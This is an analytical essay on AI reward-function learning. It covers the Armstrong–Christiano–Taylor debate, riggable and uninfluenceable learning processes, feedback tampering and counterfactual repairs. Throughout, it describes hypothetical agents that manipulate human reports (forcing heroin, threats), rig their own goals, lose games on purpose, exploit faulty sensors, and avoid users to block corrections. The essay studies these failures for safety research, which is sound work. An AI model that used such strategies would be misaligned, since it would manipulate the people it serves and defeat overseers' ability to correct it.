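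Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow only actions after which both models give the same probability to every possible signal. They prove that the value of each permitted action then equals the value the prior gives to its results, so the agent gains nothing by producing one signal instead of another. In a small simulation, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the restriction permitted only states with an accurate sensor. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and the agent might still damage its sensor by accident.

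In Taylor's two-model machine, this restriction would forbid giving the person heroin, because P predicts "like" with certainty, while Q gives it a probability of 44%. But suppose P also learns to predict that this person will say "dislike" if left alone. Q gives that answer a probability of only 56%, so the restriction would also forbid leaving the person alone. Everitt and Hutter avoid this by assuming that the two models agree whenever the signal is honest, which is a strong assumption for a machine whose predictions keep improving.

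Christiano asked why anyone would use two models. If Q describes how people with given preferences behave, it is already a predictive model, and the machine could plan with it. If Q is bad, he thought, the machine will perform badly anyway, and adding P would not fix this. Armstrong answered that the two models do different jobs. P predicts behaviour, but nobody can infer values from those predictions without something like Q to interpret them. Q might be the assumption that everything people do is rational, or that everything they do is random.

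In practice, the way a machine predicts what people say might not match the way it interprets what they say. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent never observes the user's true reward function, so it cannot learn from data how the user's reports depend on that function, and the designer has to specify the relationship. The agent can still learn to predict the reports themselves, so more data will improve its forecasts while its interpretation stays as the designer left it. If the designer lets the agent plan with its best forecasts, the result is Taylor's two-model machine, even if nobody intended to build one.

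### Preferences that depend on the situation

Armstrong rejected Taylor's reconstruction. He had in mind a machine that assumes people always take the best action open to them and knows that a person will seek more heroin after receiving it but not otherwise. These beliefs are consistent if preferences can depend on circumstances. The machine can conclude that people like heroin when someone forces it on them and dislike it at other times.

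He set out the details in a follow-up post, *Heroin model* (2016). The machine can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. The person then reacts in one of five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. The reactions have almost no value in themselves and serve only as evidence. A person forced to take heroin will strongly seek more, and a person left alone will mildly avoid it.

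The machine considers 25 possible reward functions. In five of them, the person has the same attitude to heroin whether or not it is forced on them. If they strongly like it, for example, forcing it is worth 2 and leaving them alone is worth −2, and if they mildly dislike it, the values are −1 and 1. The other 20 combine different attitudes. In one of these, the person strongly likes heroin if it is forced on them and mildly dislikes it if it is not. Forcing it is then worth 2, and leaving them alone is worth 1 because that satisfies a mild dislike. People in the response model are rational, so their reactions always match the attitude they have in that situation.

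At first the machine gives strong dislike and mild dislike a probability of 45% each, leaving 10% for everything else. The expected reward is at most 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15 for forcing heroin and at least 1.15 for leaving the person alone, so the machine leaves them alone. Suppose the machine then learns, before acting, how people react in both situations. Only the mixed reward function described above fits both reactions, so the machine becomes certain of it. The expected reward is now 2 for forcing heroin and 1 for leaving the person alone, so the machine forces heroin on the person.

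This machine is a consistent Bayesian. It uses the same model to predict and to interpret, and it treats the person's reward function as fixed. Conservation of expected evidence also holds, because the machine is already certain of the reward function and will remain so whatever it does. It forces heroin on people because it believes they like having it forced on them, not to make them seek more. It still behaves like a machine that set out to create a craving and then satisfy it.

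Christiano had assumed that a machine which recognised its effect on people's words would not take them at face value. Armstrong's machine recognises that its action changes how people react, but still takes their words at face value because it attributes the difference to a preference they had all along. The response model P(report | θ, situation) allows for this, because the learner can change the situation while θ stays the same. The step from "preferences are fixed and people are reliable" to "nobody can influence their reports" is valid only if the preferences do not depend on anything the learner controls.

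Taylor's original machine cannot make this mistake, because none of its reward functions distinguishes between forced heroin and other heroin. Suppose it learns that a person would say "like" after receiving heroin and "dislike" without it. If errors are independent, someone who likes heroin would give this pair of answers with probability 0.8 × 0.2, and someone who dislikes it with probability 0.2 × 0.8. These are equal, so the probability that the person likes heroin stays at 40%, and the machine still declines.

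But ruling out preferences that depend on circumstances would be a poor solution, since people have many of them. One commenter on *Heroin model* suggested replacing heroin with a sock. If someone who receives one sock then looks for another, a machine could reasonably infer that having one sock makes a second worth having. The mathematics is the same for heroin, but the cases differ in whether the action gave the person a reason to want more or overrode what they wanted.

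Armstrong therefore places the error in the response model. The correct model would account for forced heroin making everyone seek more, whatever their preferences were. The machine would then learn nothing from that reaction, only from the mild avoidance of people left alone. With his prior, and assuming people are otherwise rational, forcing heroin on people would be worth less than −0.45 and leaving them alone would be worth 1. Better predictions about people made the machine behave worse, and it cannot find the correct model by observing them, because a sufficiently complicated reward function makes any behaviour look rational.

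### How much the heroin example shows

The most serious objection to Armstrong's model concerns the figures 2 and 1. In the comments on *Heroin model*, a critic pointed out that the person never chooses whether the machine forces heroin on them. Their behaviour shows what they want in each situation, but not which situation they prefer. Suppose we subtract 3 from the value of every outcome in which the machine forces heroin. The person would behave as before, but forcing it would now be worth −1 instead of 2, so the machine would leave them alone. The outcome therefore depends on how the designer sets the scale, or on the prior.

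Armstrong explained that the machine was meant to estimate the size of the reward from the strength of the behaviour, so a strong craving would indicate a large reward. The critic asked why craving heroin should be evidence that having it is very good, when it could equally be evidence that being without it is very bad. Armstrong conceded that this was a good point. Another reader described a drug whose only effect is to cure the terrible withdrawal symptoms it causes. A perfectly rational person would avoid this drug, but if they had taken it once, they would seek it desperately while wishing they had never started.

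The critic also considered a case where the person has some control over which situation they are in. Suppose another event always accompanies the forced heroin, and the person can help or hinder that event. A rational person who disliked the combination would try to prevent the event, and the machine could learn from this. If the person neither helped nor hindered it, the machine should conclude that the two situations are about equally good, so it has no reason to bring about either. This is a reasonable way to set the scale when people can influence what happens to them, but it is less useful when the machine acts before they can respond.

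They also disagreed about how to describe the behaviour. Armstrong called it manipulating people so that their preferences become easier to satisfy. The critic thought this suggested a machine that would make people want things that are already true, such as the speed of light exceeding 100 metres per second, and saw no argument that the machine would do so. The critic added that heroin might make preferences harder to satisfy, if the person came to want twice as much as the machine could supply. Armstrong replied that heroin was only a first step. Once the person was dependent, the machine could offer more in return for their agreement that any reward function it named was their true one. The critic predicted that a precise version of this argument would contain a visible flaw, and Armstrong did not give a precise version in that exchange.

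The other example Armstrong gave Christiano avoids the problem of scale. Someone threatens a person with a gun and tells them to report that they are maximally happy. A sensible model would imply that the person is lying, but Armstrong said that a model in which people are perfectly rational would imply that people really like being threatened this way.

In this example, the person reports how happy they are instead of choosing between options within one situation. If the learner treats these reports as accurate, it can compare the two situations directly, and subtracting a constant from the value of one would contradict what the person said. A learner that can predict how threatened people answer will then rate threats as highly as anything else it could do. Allowing for random errors would not help much, because people under threat all misreport in the same direction. The conclusion depends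 on treating ratings as truthful in all circumstances, which is a stronger assumption than that people choose rationally, but a natural one for a system that collects scores.

Christiano and Taylor were therefore right about Armstrong's original claim. A learner that uses a single model in which it cannot affect preferences has no reason to push reports towards the preferences easiest for it to satisfy. But Armstrong was right that this does not make its behaviour safe. His heroin figures depend on a scale he didn't justify, but his threat example shows a consistent Bayesian learner reaching a harmful conclusion because it trusts reports that its own actions distort.

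By the end, they disagreed more about what to call the danger than about its source. Armstrong said he had not seen anyone propose a decent Bayesian approach. Christiano partly agreed, because it is very hard to specify how observations relate to preferences, and he was sceptical that anyone could do it. But he replied that if this was Armstrong's objection, it would be a much more direct criticism of IRL on its own terms.

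### Actual and believed influence

A learner that wrongly thinks it has no influence may still end up with distorted evidence. *CIRL Wireheading* (2017) describes a robot in an assistance game with two states. In one, it correctly observes what its supervisor does, while in the other its observations are corrupt but it assumes they are sound. The supervisor prefers the first state, and when the robot is in the second she tries to move it out. The robot sees her take the opposite action and infers that she wants it to stay. After initially letting her decide, it chooses to remain in the corrupt state permanently.

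The robot reached the corrupt state while learning, not to get a better report. It misread what it saw there and then had a reason to stay. A commenter thought it would be more natural for the human to act irrationally than for the robot to misread her. The post's author replied that drugs or propaganda could be modelled in much the same way. A robot that falsely believes reports can't be influenced therefore has no motive to corrupt them, but it also has no reason to be suspicious of them.

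The false belief may not last, either. Taylor asked Armstrong whether he was worried that her machine would make bad predictions and eventually replace its model. The model predicts that 44% of people will say "like" after receiving heroin, so it gives ten in a row a probability of less than 1 in 3,000. If that happened, a machine able to revise its assumptions would look for a better explanation. It might conclude that heroin makes the answers worthless, which is correct and safe. But it might also keep its old interpretation and add a better predictor, as in the two-model machine, or conclude that people like heroin after receiving it. All three would predict the answers equally well.

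A learner can also make the opposite mistake and believe that it influences what people say when it does not. If Taylor's machine thought that its question determined the answer, it would ignore an honest reply, stay at 40% and lose the benefit of asking, which was worth 1. The safest case is a learner that has no influence and knows it, such as the office-supplies robot, which receives all its evidence before it acts. It can still misread that evidence, but its actions cannot make the evidence worse.

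The table lists these combinations for learners that plan with an explicit model of people. A system trained by RLHF does not necessarily have such a model.

| What the learner can influence in fact | What it can influence according to its model | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | It has no reason to steer and no means of doing so. Its conclusions are as good as its prior and response model. |
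| Nothing | Reports | It may waste effort on steering, or dismiss honest answers as its own work. |
| Reports | Nothing | It has no reason to steer, but it believes any report that it distorts by accident. The robot in *CIRL Wireheading* then stays where its evidence is corrupt. |
| Reports | Reports, and it knows how its actions distort them | It has no reason to bias reports. It may press people for more informative ones, as Everitt and colleagues warn. |
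| Reports | Reports when it predicts them, but not when it interprets them | It produces reports that point to easily satisfied preferences, as in Taylor's two-model machine and the chess example of Everitt and Hutter. |
| Reports, and perhaps preferences | Reports, which it takes as truthful in every situation | It may create situations in which people report or display strong satisfaction, as in the threat example and *Heroin model*. |
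| Preferences | Nothing | It has no reason to change people, but it mistakes a preference it has created for one they always had. |
| Preferences | Preferences, and it counts the new ones | It has a reason to give people preferences that are easier to satisfy. This is Christiano's second exception. |

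## When is a learning process immune to the learner's own influence?

Armstrong, Christiano and Taylor were arguing about particular machines, and had to work out case by case the assumptions about people built into each one. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties a designer could test for in any machine that learns a reward function while acting on it. A learning process is unriggable if its expected conclusion about the reward function is the same whatever the agent does. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent discovers but cannot alter.

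Both properties depend on how the agent's actions can affect the conclusion, so a learning process can lack them even if the agent never intends to steer the conclusion. The agents in the examples below do steer it deliberately, because each can predict how its actions will affect what it concludes and picks the plan with the highest expected reward.

### Histories, environments and conclusions

The agent alternates between taking an action and receiving an observation for a fixed number of steps. The whole sequence is a complete history, h. An environment, μ (mu), gives the probability of each next observation, given the history so far and the agent's latest action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior over the possible ones. Its policy, π (pi), gives the probability of each action at each point. A reward function, R, assigns a number to every complete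 history.

A learning process is a set of probabilities P(R | h), which state how likely each reward function is to be the right one after each complete history. These probabilities need not come from Bayes' rule or from any model of people. The definition therefore covers a hand-written rule such as "whatever the user says is right" as well as inference from a response model. The agent maximises the reward it expects from the function it will have learned by the end:

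value(π) = Σ P(h | π) × [ Σ P(R | h) × R(h) ]

This is Dewey's formula again, applied to a whole policy. To test whether the process is unriggable, replace the score R(h) with the reward function R itself:

Σ P(h | π) × [ Σ P(R | h) × R ]

The result is an average of reward functions. The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point the agent might reach, and riggable otherwise. With only two candidate reward functions, this means that no choice of policy can change the expected probability of either. Armstrong had wanted values to share this property, called conservation of expected evidence, with ordinary beliefs.

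For the process to be uninfluenceable, there must also be a set of probabilities P(R | μ) that link reward functions to environments, such that for every history:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), where the sum runs over the environments μ

A learning process is uninfluenceable when the environment determines which reward function is right and the history matters only as evidence about the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent cannot expect to shift its own beliefs about which environment it is in.

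### One process under three priors

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child can ask either parent, gets a definite answer, and treats it as final. Banking is easier to succeed in, so its reward function gives a reward of 10, while the one for medicine gives 1.

There are four possible environments. Both parents would say "banker" in BB and "doctor" in DD. In BD the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and in DB the reverse. The learning process is the same throughout, but whether it is immune to the child's influence depends on the child's prior.

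| The child's prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Status of the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB and DD equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| BD certain | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents are sure to agree, banking is the right career in BB and medicine in DD. Asking either parent only reveals which environment the child is in.

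If all four environments are equally likely, the child still cannot push the expected answer either way, but the process is influenceable because nothing settles the right career in BD until the child picks a parent. When the mother says "banker", BB and BD remain possible and the child becomes certain of banking. If the process were uninfluenceable, banking would therefore have to be right in BD. But when the father says "doctor", BD and DD remain possible and the child becomes certain of medicine, so medicine would have to be right in BD, which is a contradiction.

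If the child is certain of BD, it can have whichever career it likes. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so it asks the mother.

Armstrong's later post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives the general rule for this example. The mother says "banker" with probability P(BB) + P(BD), and the father with probability P(BB) + P(DB). The process is therefore unriggable when BD and DB are equally likely, and uninfluenceable when neither is possible.

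The post points out that equal probabilities are a coincidence that new information can easily upset. Suppose the child begins with all four environments equally likely and then finds its mother's diary, which raises the chance that she would say "banker" to 80% and reveals nothing about the father. BD now has a probability of 40% and DB only 10%. Asking the mother is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, while asking the father is worth 5.5, so true information has made the process riggable. If the parents had agreed on a career in advance, the diary would have changed the odds equally for both.

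The same weakness led Armstrong to require that his equality hold given any fact. His earlier post *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes an uninfluenceable process as one that remains unriggable whatever background information the agent has. It links rigging to the sophisticated version of "cake or death" and influence to the ultra-sophisticated version.

A small increase in what the agent can do may also let it influence a learning process that it previously could not. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards a private section of a forum and earns reward for admitting users who know the password. If the bot can only wait for passwords, or send a fixed message asking for them, it cannot affect whether a user knows the password. If it can send any message, its best plan is to tell everyone the password and then let them in. One commenter rightly objected that knowing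 the password was always a poor substitute for having permission, but the substitute worked until the bot could give out the password.

### Why an unriggable process can still be manipulated

An agent that cannot bias an answer may still make it fail to reflect what people want. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn’t enough* describes an agent that considers two reward functions equally likely and decides between them by asking people. It can refrain from asking, ask casually, or ask emphatically. It can also build the robot mentioned earlier, which rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or a robot that works out what people are about to answer and rewires them to say the opposite. All five options leave the expected probability of each reward function at one half.

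A random answer still ends the agent's indecision. Random rewiring, as with the delivery robot's device, is therefore as valuable to the agent as asking people, and more valuable if they are slow to reply. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* therefore describes influence as a kind of artificial learning, in which agents randomise their preferences when the real learning process is slow or incomplete.

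Armstrong's 2018 post *Reward function learning* makes the same point with an example that has no machine that alters people. A robot can ask either an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash, and the infant answers at random. If the robot accepts the first answer it hears and considers all combinations of their answers equally likely, the process is unriggable, so the robot can ask whichever person is closer.

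In the chess example of Armstrong and colleagues, the agent can reverse its goal. A coin toss decides which side it plays. On heads, the agent plays white and earns 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and earns 1 if white does not win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions but not the sides. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent earns its reward by losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent wins half its games when it tries, and can always lose when it wants to, playing normally is worth 0.5 and swapping is worth 1.

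### What it takes to make an unriggable process uninfluenceable

Making a learning process uninfluenceable, so that it learns about a fact the agent's actions cannot change, does not necessarily fix the problems that remain in an unriggable one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, with a possibly different set of environments, that gives the same expected reward function after every complete history. The new environments also produce the same observations with the same probabilities, so the two processes assign the same value to every policy and have the same optimal behaviour. The set of all deterministic environments, in which the agent's actions fully determine what it observes, is always large enough to construct the uninfluenceable process.

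In the career example with all four environments equally likely, their construction uses new reward functions. If B is the banking function and D is the medical one, the right function is 1.5 × B − 0.5 × D in BB, 1.5 × D − 0.5 × B in DD, and an equal mixture of B and D in BD and DB. When the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and their functions average to B. The child therefore acts as before, although in two of the environments it is pursuing a combination that neither parent would recognise.

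*why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* reaches the same result by introducing a ghost that has an opinion about the child's career. After the child chooses a parent, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. There are now only two environments, one for each opinion the ghost might hold. The child still hears "banker" half the time from either parent, but the answer now depends on the ghost's opinion, which the child cannot change.

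Armstrong and colleagues do not apply the theorem to the chess game, so the following derivation is not theirs. A hidden fact about which colour ought to win can play the ghost's role. Suppose that white and black are equally likely to be that colour, that the fact exists before the agent acts, and that the coin responds to the agent's choice. When white ought to win, the coin lands heads if the agent leaves the reward functions alone and tails if it swaps them. When black ought to win, the coin does the reverse.

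| Agent's choice | Coin | Reward function in the original game | Colour that ought to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Heads | White wins | White |
| Leave alone | Tails | White does not win | Black |
| Swap | Heads | White does not win | Black |
| Swap | Tails | White wins | White |

Heads and tails remain equally likely after either choice, and each history leads to the same reward function as before. The process is now uninfluenceable, because the agent can't control which colour ought to win. But swapping is still worth 1 and playing normally 0.5, so the agent swaps and loses on purpose. In the new description, the agent keeps the same goal but arranges to play the side that ought to lose.

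The agent's own experience could never distinguish the two descriptions, because they differ in what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise, which it does not observe. A designer who knows the coin is ordinary can reject the second description, but an agent with the wrong prior would satisfy the definition and swap anyway. The appendix to the theorem uses such environments in a variant of the career example, where the parents write down their answers, the child chooses one parent, and the child then sees both answers. To make the process uninfluenceable, the proof adds twelve impossible environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written.

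### Immunity does not ensure that the agent learns the right thing

An uninfluenceable process can pursue the wrong goal even with a correct prior. *Reward function learning* gives three examples: a process that never learns anything, one that finds out what the adult wants and does the opposite, and one that always follows the infant. In each case the conclusion depends on a fact outside the agent's control, but the designer has chosen the wrong fact or drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

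The definition leaves P(R | μ) entirely to the designer. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong argues that people's preferences are not ordinary facts about the world that the designer could point to, so an agent also needs bridging assumptions that tell it how to update its beliefs about a person's preferences when that person acts. The response model from the first section is one such assumption. An uninfluenceable process can still rest on a bad bridging assumption, as in *Heroin model*, where the machine was certain of the wrong reward function before it acted.

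There may also be no suitable fact for the process to learn. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one reader distinguished narrow values, such as wanting to have a nice time now, from ambitious values about how the universe should be in the long run. The reader thought that many narrow values probably exist when the agent starts, but that ambitious ones probably do not exist in enough detail to act on. Another reader replied that all of a person's values are implicit in the algorithm their brain is running, and asked why anyone should otherwise care about values that appear only after long reflection. The first reader answered that the brain's algorithm causes both behaviour and, after reflection, ambitious values, whereas IRL assumes that the values cause the behaviour. On this view, caring about the outcome of reflection is itself a narrow value.

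Preferences that form partly through conversation with the agent are a serious difficulty for the formalism. An environment that exists before the conversation does not determine such a preference unless it also specifies which conversation counts. In the comments on *Reward function learning*, Armstrong says that when an AI asks people what they want, the AI learns about their preferences, they learn about their own preferences, and they form new ones. He does not think anyone can separate these cleanly, and he sees no clear line between manipulating people and helping them sort out their preferences.

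A commenter suggested that a machine could keep learning separate from influence by asking only the most informative questions and not predicting how they might sway people. Armstrong objected that the most informative series of questions might end with the person asking for a lobotomy and permanent drugged pleasure. The commenter answered that if a machine conserves expected evidence, no sequence of questions can raise its expected score for such an outcome. Armstrong replied that this is exactly his definition of unriggable, which the same post had already found insufficient. The commenter's design removes the incentive to steer towards one answer, but it does not prevent a question from having effects that the machine has failed to predict.

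### Giving up reward for certain

Armstrong and colleagues show that if a designer tolerates some rigging because uninfluenceability is so hard to achieve, the agent may sacrifice reward with certainty. They define this as choosing one policy when another would have earned more under every reward function the agent is considering, whatever happens.

A child who is certain that its parents disagree can choose an action that is worse under both reward functions. Suppose asking the mother yields a reward of 9 under the banking function and 0 under the medical function, while asking the father yields 10 and 1. Asking the father is better by 1 under both functions. But the child asks the mother, because asking her leads to the banking function and a reward of 9, whereas asking the father leads to the medical function and a reward of 1.

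An agent that acts optimally under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. The average reward function is the same whatever the agent does, so it gains nothing from giving up reward merely to change which function it learns. A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal agent sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces each function with another, so that any weighted average of two old functions becomes the same weighted average of the two new ones.

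The proof shows how to find the relabelling. In the career example, the function that the mother's answer leads to can have a value of 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father. The function that the father's answer leads to can have a value of −1 for asking the mother and 0 for asking the father. Asking the father is again better by 1 under both functions. But the child values each choice by the function it will end up with, which gives 1 for asking the mother and 0 for asking the father.

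The theorem doesn't mean that every riggable agent will behave this way. With the original rewards of 10 and 1 and no penalty, the child sacrifices nothing, because asking the mother carries no greater penalty than asking the father. But good behaviour under a riggable process depends on the particular reward functions, and designers who use learning because they cannot specify those functions are badly placed to check them.

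Riggable agents can also act to justify what they have already done. In *Reward function learning*, a robot can pull a lever that determines whether cooking or washing was the right chore. Its best plan is to cook two pizzas and then set the lever to cooking. The trip to the lever produces nothing itself, but the robot makes it so that cooking was the right chore and the pizzas it has already cooked count.

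### Three failures on a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a grid of twelve squares. The money is directly north of the agent's starting square and a stethoscope is directly south. The father is one square west and the mother is two squares east. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the money if banking is the right career, and a reward of 1 for reaching the stethoscope if medicine is. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The first parent the agent visits tells it which career to follow, and if it visits neither, it stays evenly divided between the two careers.

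The agents learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. For comparison, a second agent aimed at whatever the mother would say, which was correct by definition in the experiment. This table gives the values of the optimal policies the two agents converged on.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its value by its own process | Its true value | Value for the comparison agent |
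|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Visits nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Visits the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Visits the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

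When the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard agent still walks to her and back, which takes five moves instead of one, because the learning process counts only answers she has actually given. Without her answer, the money would be worth half of 10, less 0.1 for the move, or 4.9. The detour also sacrifices reward with certainty, since going straight to the money would save four moves under either reward function.

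When both parents are certain to say "doctor", the agent avoids them for the same reason. With an evenly divided conclusion, the money is worth 4.9, while hearing "doctor" would leave the agent with at most 0.7. It takes the money, but because medicine is correct, it earns nothing and loses 0.1 for the move. This is a version of the cake-or-death problem that arises with an ordinary learning algorithm.

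When all four combinations are equally likely, the process is unriggable, and the agent visits the father because he is closer. It expects 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", an average of 5.2. If the mother would have disagreed, the agent collects the wrong object and gets −0.3. The parents disagree half the time, so its true average is (5.2 − 0.3) / 2 = 2.45. The comparison agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0. The two agents behave alike only when the parents are sure to agree.

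These results demonstrate that such failures can occur, but provide no evidence about how often they occur in larger systems. One can work out the best policies by hand, and the experiment confirms that Q-learning finds them. The true values depend on treating the mother as the authority. If the father's answer were correct, the agent that scored 2.45 would score 5.2.

### Learning what people would have said

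The comparison agent uses a repair that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago. The agent cannot change the past, so the process is uninfluenceable. If they tell it to maximise whatever function the envelope contains an hour from now, the agent can write its own. The repair is to tell it to maximise the function that someone would have put in the envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but its own message gives it no information about what the other person would have written.

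To apply this to any process, the designer chooses a default policy, π₀, that the agent does not have to follow. The right reward function in each environment is then the one that the original process would have learned under the default:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h), where the sum runs over complete histories h

On the grid, the default policy is to walk east to the mother. This makes banking the correct answer in the environment where the parents disagree, whether or not the agent visits her. The agent has a reason to ask her only if it doesn't already know what she would say. The method generalizes the fix for the wristband robot, which was to serve guests according to whether they would have had a wristband after an ID check.

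The default policy determines what the agent treats as correct, so the designer has to choose it well. One option is to do nothing. In the comments on *Reward function learning*, Armstrong describes another, the policy of an agent that learns without trying to maximise anything, but says the challenge is to define such an agent. The construction also preserves any fault in the original process that does not depend on the agent's influence. For example, if the default policy is to ask the infant, the agent will pursue what the infant would have said.

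The agent must also predict a world that it knows to be unreal. Armstrong (2015) discussed building hypotheticals of this kind in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, and Christiano warned that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs. A running agent has overwhelming evidence that somebody switched it on. If it asks what else would be true given the extremely unlikely event that nobody did, it may arrive at a bizarre explanation instead of predicting an ordinary day without the agent.

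The appendix to the 2020 paper gives an algebraic alternative that makes a process unriggable by adding a correction to its reward functions after each action. In one example, an action leads to either R or R′ with equal probability, while the default always leads to R. The correction changes R to 1.5 × R − 0.5 × R′ and R′ to 0.5 × R + 0.5 × R′, which average to R. The agent can no longer expect to push its conclusion away from R, but in the outcome where the original process settled on R, the agent now works partly against R′.

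### Other designs and what they cost

Everitt and colleagues treat the same problem as a form of reward tampering called feedback tampering, in which the agent interferes with how people train or update its reward function, for example by sending itself an update that appears to come from the manufacturer. They compare several designs on the grid of rocks and diamonds described earlier, where the user can correct the faulty reward function.

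In one design, the agent judges every plan by its current reward function, including any steps after an update, so it gains nothing extra by rewriting the function. But if it foresees that an update would change its later actions, it has a reason to prevent the update, so on the grid it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The naive delivery robot avoided the restaurant for the same reason. If the agent instead plans as though its current function will control all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or change the function, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. But it doesn't prepare for corrections, so it may carry rocks to the goal area for some time and then have to remove them to make room for diamonds.

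Their version of the counterfactual design uses a safe policy that goes to the user and stays there. If the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that under this policy she would have corrected its reward function to favour diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. The designer doesn't need to specify how her reports depend on preferences that nobody can observe, as they would for an agent that infers her true preferences. The agent only has to predict her corrections, which it can learn to do from experience if they have the same causes in the real and hypothetical worlds. This is easier because the agent aims at the corrections she would have made without manipulation, not at her true preferences. Those corrections may be good evidence of what she wants, but she could still be mistaken.

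None of this protects the inputs to the reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that covers its view with pictures of diamonds, so that a good reward function counts diamonds that don't exist. An agent can also exploit an error it didn't cause. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues consider agents that seek out situations in which a faulty sensor already reports the maximum reward, and find that traditional methods perform poorly even under strong simplifying assumptions.

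Uninfluenceable learning also requires designers to settle much in advance. On the grid, asking the mother means entering her square. In the real world, someone would have to define what counts as asking and who counts as a parent, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that this may require working out how symbols get their meaning. They also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent's behaviour can affect whether and how they modify it. A designer who removes this influence therefore also stops people from correcting the process.

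Protections against manipulated feedback can also block some honest feedback. Under the counterfactual design, if a user changes her mind because of something that happened after she switched the agent on, the agent may ignore her correction, since she would not have made it under the safe policy. An agent that infers her true preferences may also ignore a correction if its response model wrongly treats the correction as uninformative.

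Everitt and colleagues suggest recovering some of this control by having the agent learn through an uninfluenceable process but plan as though that process will never change. The agent would then have no reason to prevent people from changing the process. If the process caused trouble, the user could replace it with one that always returns the current reward function. She would still have to notice the trouble and have a reward function she is willing to keep. In *Reward function learning*, Armstrong says that anything involving human feedback is generally riggable, and that designers might accept a little rigging in return for other good qualities. He proposes research on how to measure and limit the rigging.

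## Can a learner tell a person's mistakes from their preferences?

A learner that receives all its evidence before it acts, like the office-supplies robot in the first section, cannot influence its own conclusion. But even if the person's preferences also never change, the learner sees only what the person does, and people often act against their own aims. To find out what the person wants, the learner has to decide which of their actions were mistakes.

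Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), showed that a learner cannot tell a person's mistakes from their preferences by behaviour alone. This holds even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation and exactly how the environment works, and so could learn nothing from further observation.

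### Behaviour fixes only a pair

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person using two unknowns. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. It serves as a response model, but without random errors. A planner and a reward function are a possible explanation of the policy π that the learner observes whenever p(R) = π.

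This equation doesn't rule out any reward function, because every R satisfies it when paired with a planner that ignores R and always outputs π.

Suppose a woman sets her alarm for six every evening, when she could set it for eight, and stays in bed when it rings. At least five explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for setting six / eight | Reward for getting up / staying in bed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible in the evening, acts against her wishes in the morning | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
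| Fully rational | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Fully anti-rational, always picks the worst option | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 |
| Indifferent, acts the same whatever the rewards | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Acts against her wishes in the evening, sensible in the morning | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |

An assistant that accepted the first explanation might move the clock across the room. Under the second, it would leave her alone. Under the third, it would try to stop her from doing either thing, and under the fourth, it would have no reason to act. The last explanation reverses every sign in the first. It could still be true, since she might set the alarm out of guilt and be glad to stay in bed.

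The explanations in the middle three rows can be constructed for any policy. The fully rational explanation assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and assumes that they take the action with the highest immediate reward. A learner that concludes a threatened person is content makes a similar assumption. The anti-rational explanation reverses the signs of the rewards and assumes that the person takes the action with the lowest reward. The indifferent explanation sets every reward to 0.

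The learner also cannot guarantee low regret by choosing a cautious policy. Regret is the amount by which the learner's policy falls short of the best one for the person's true reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the learner chooses, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. The learner cannot rule out that reward function without assumptions about the planner.

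### Why simpler explanations do not help

When many theories fit the data, people often prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

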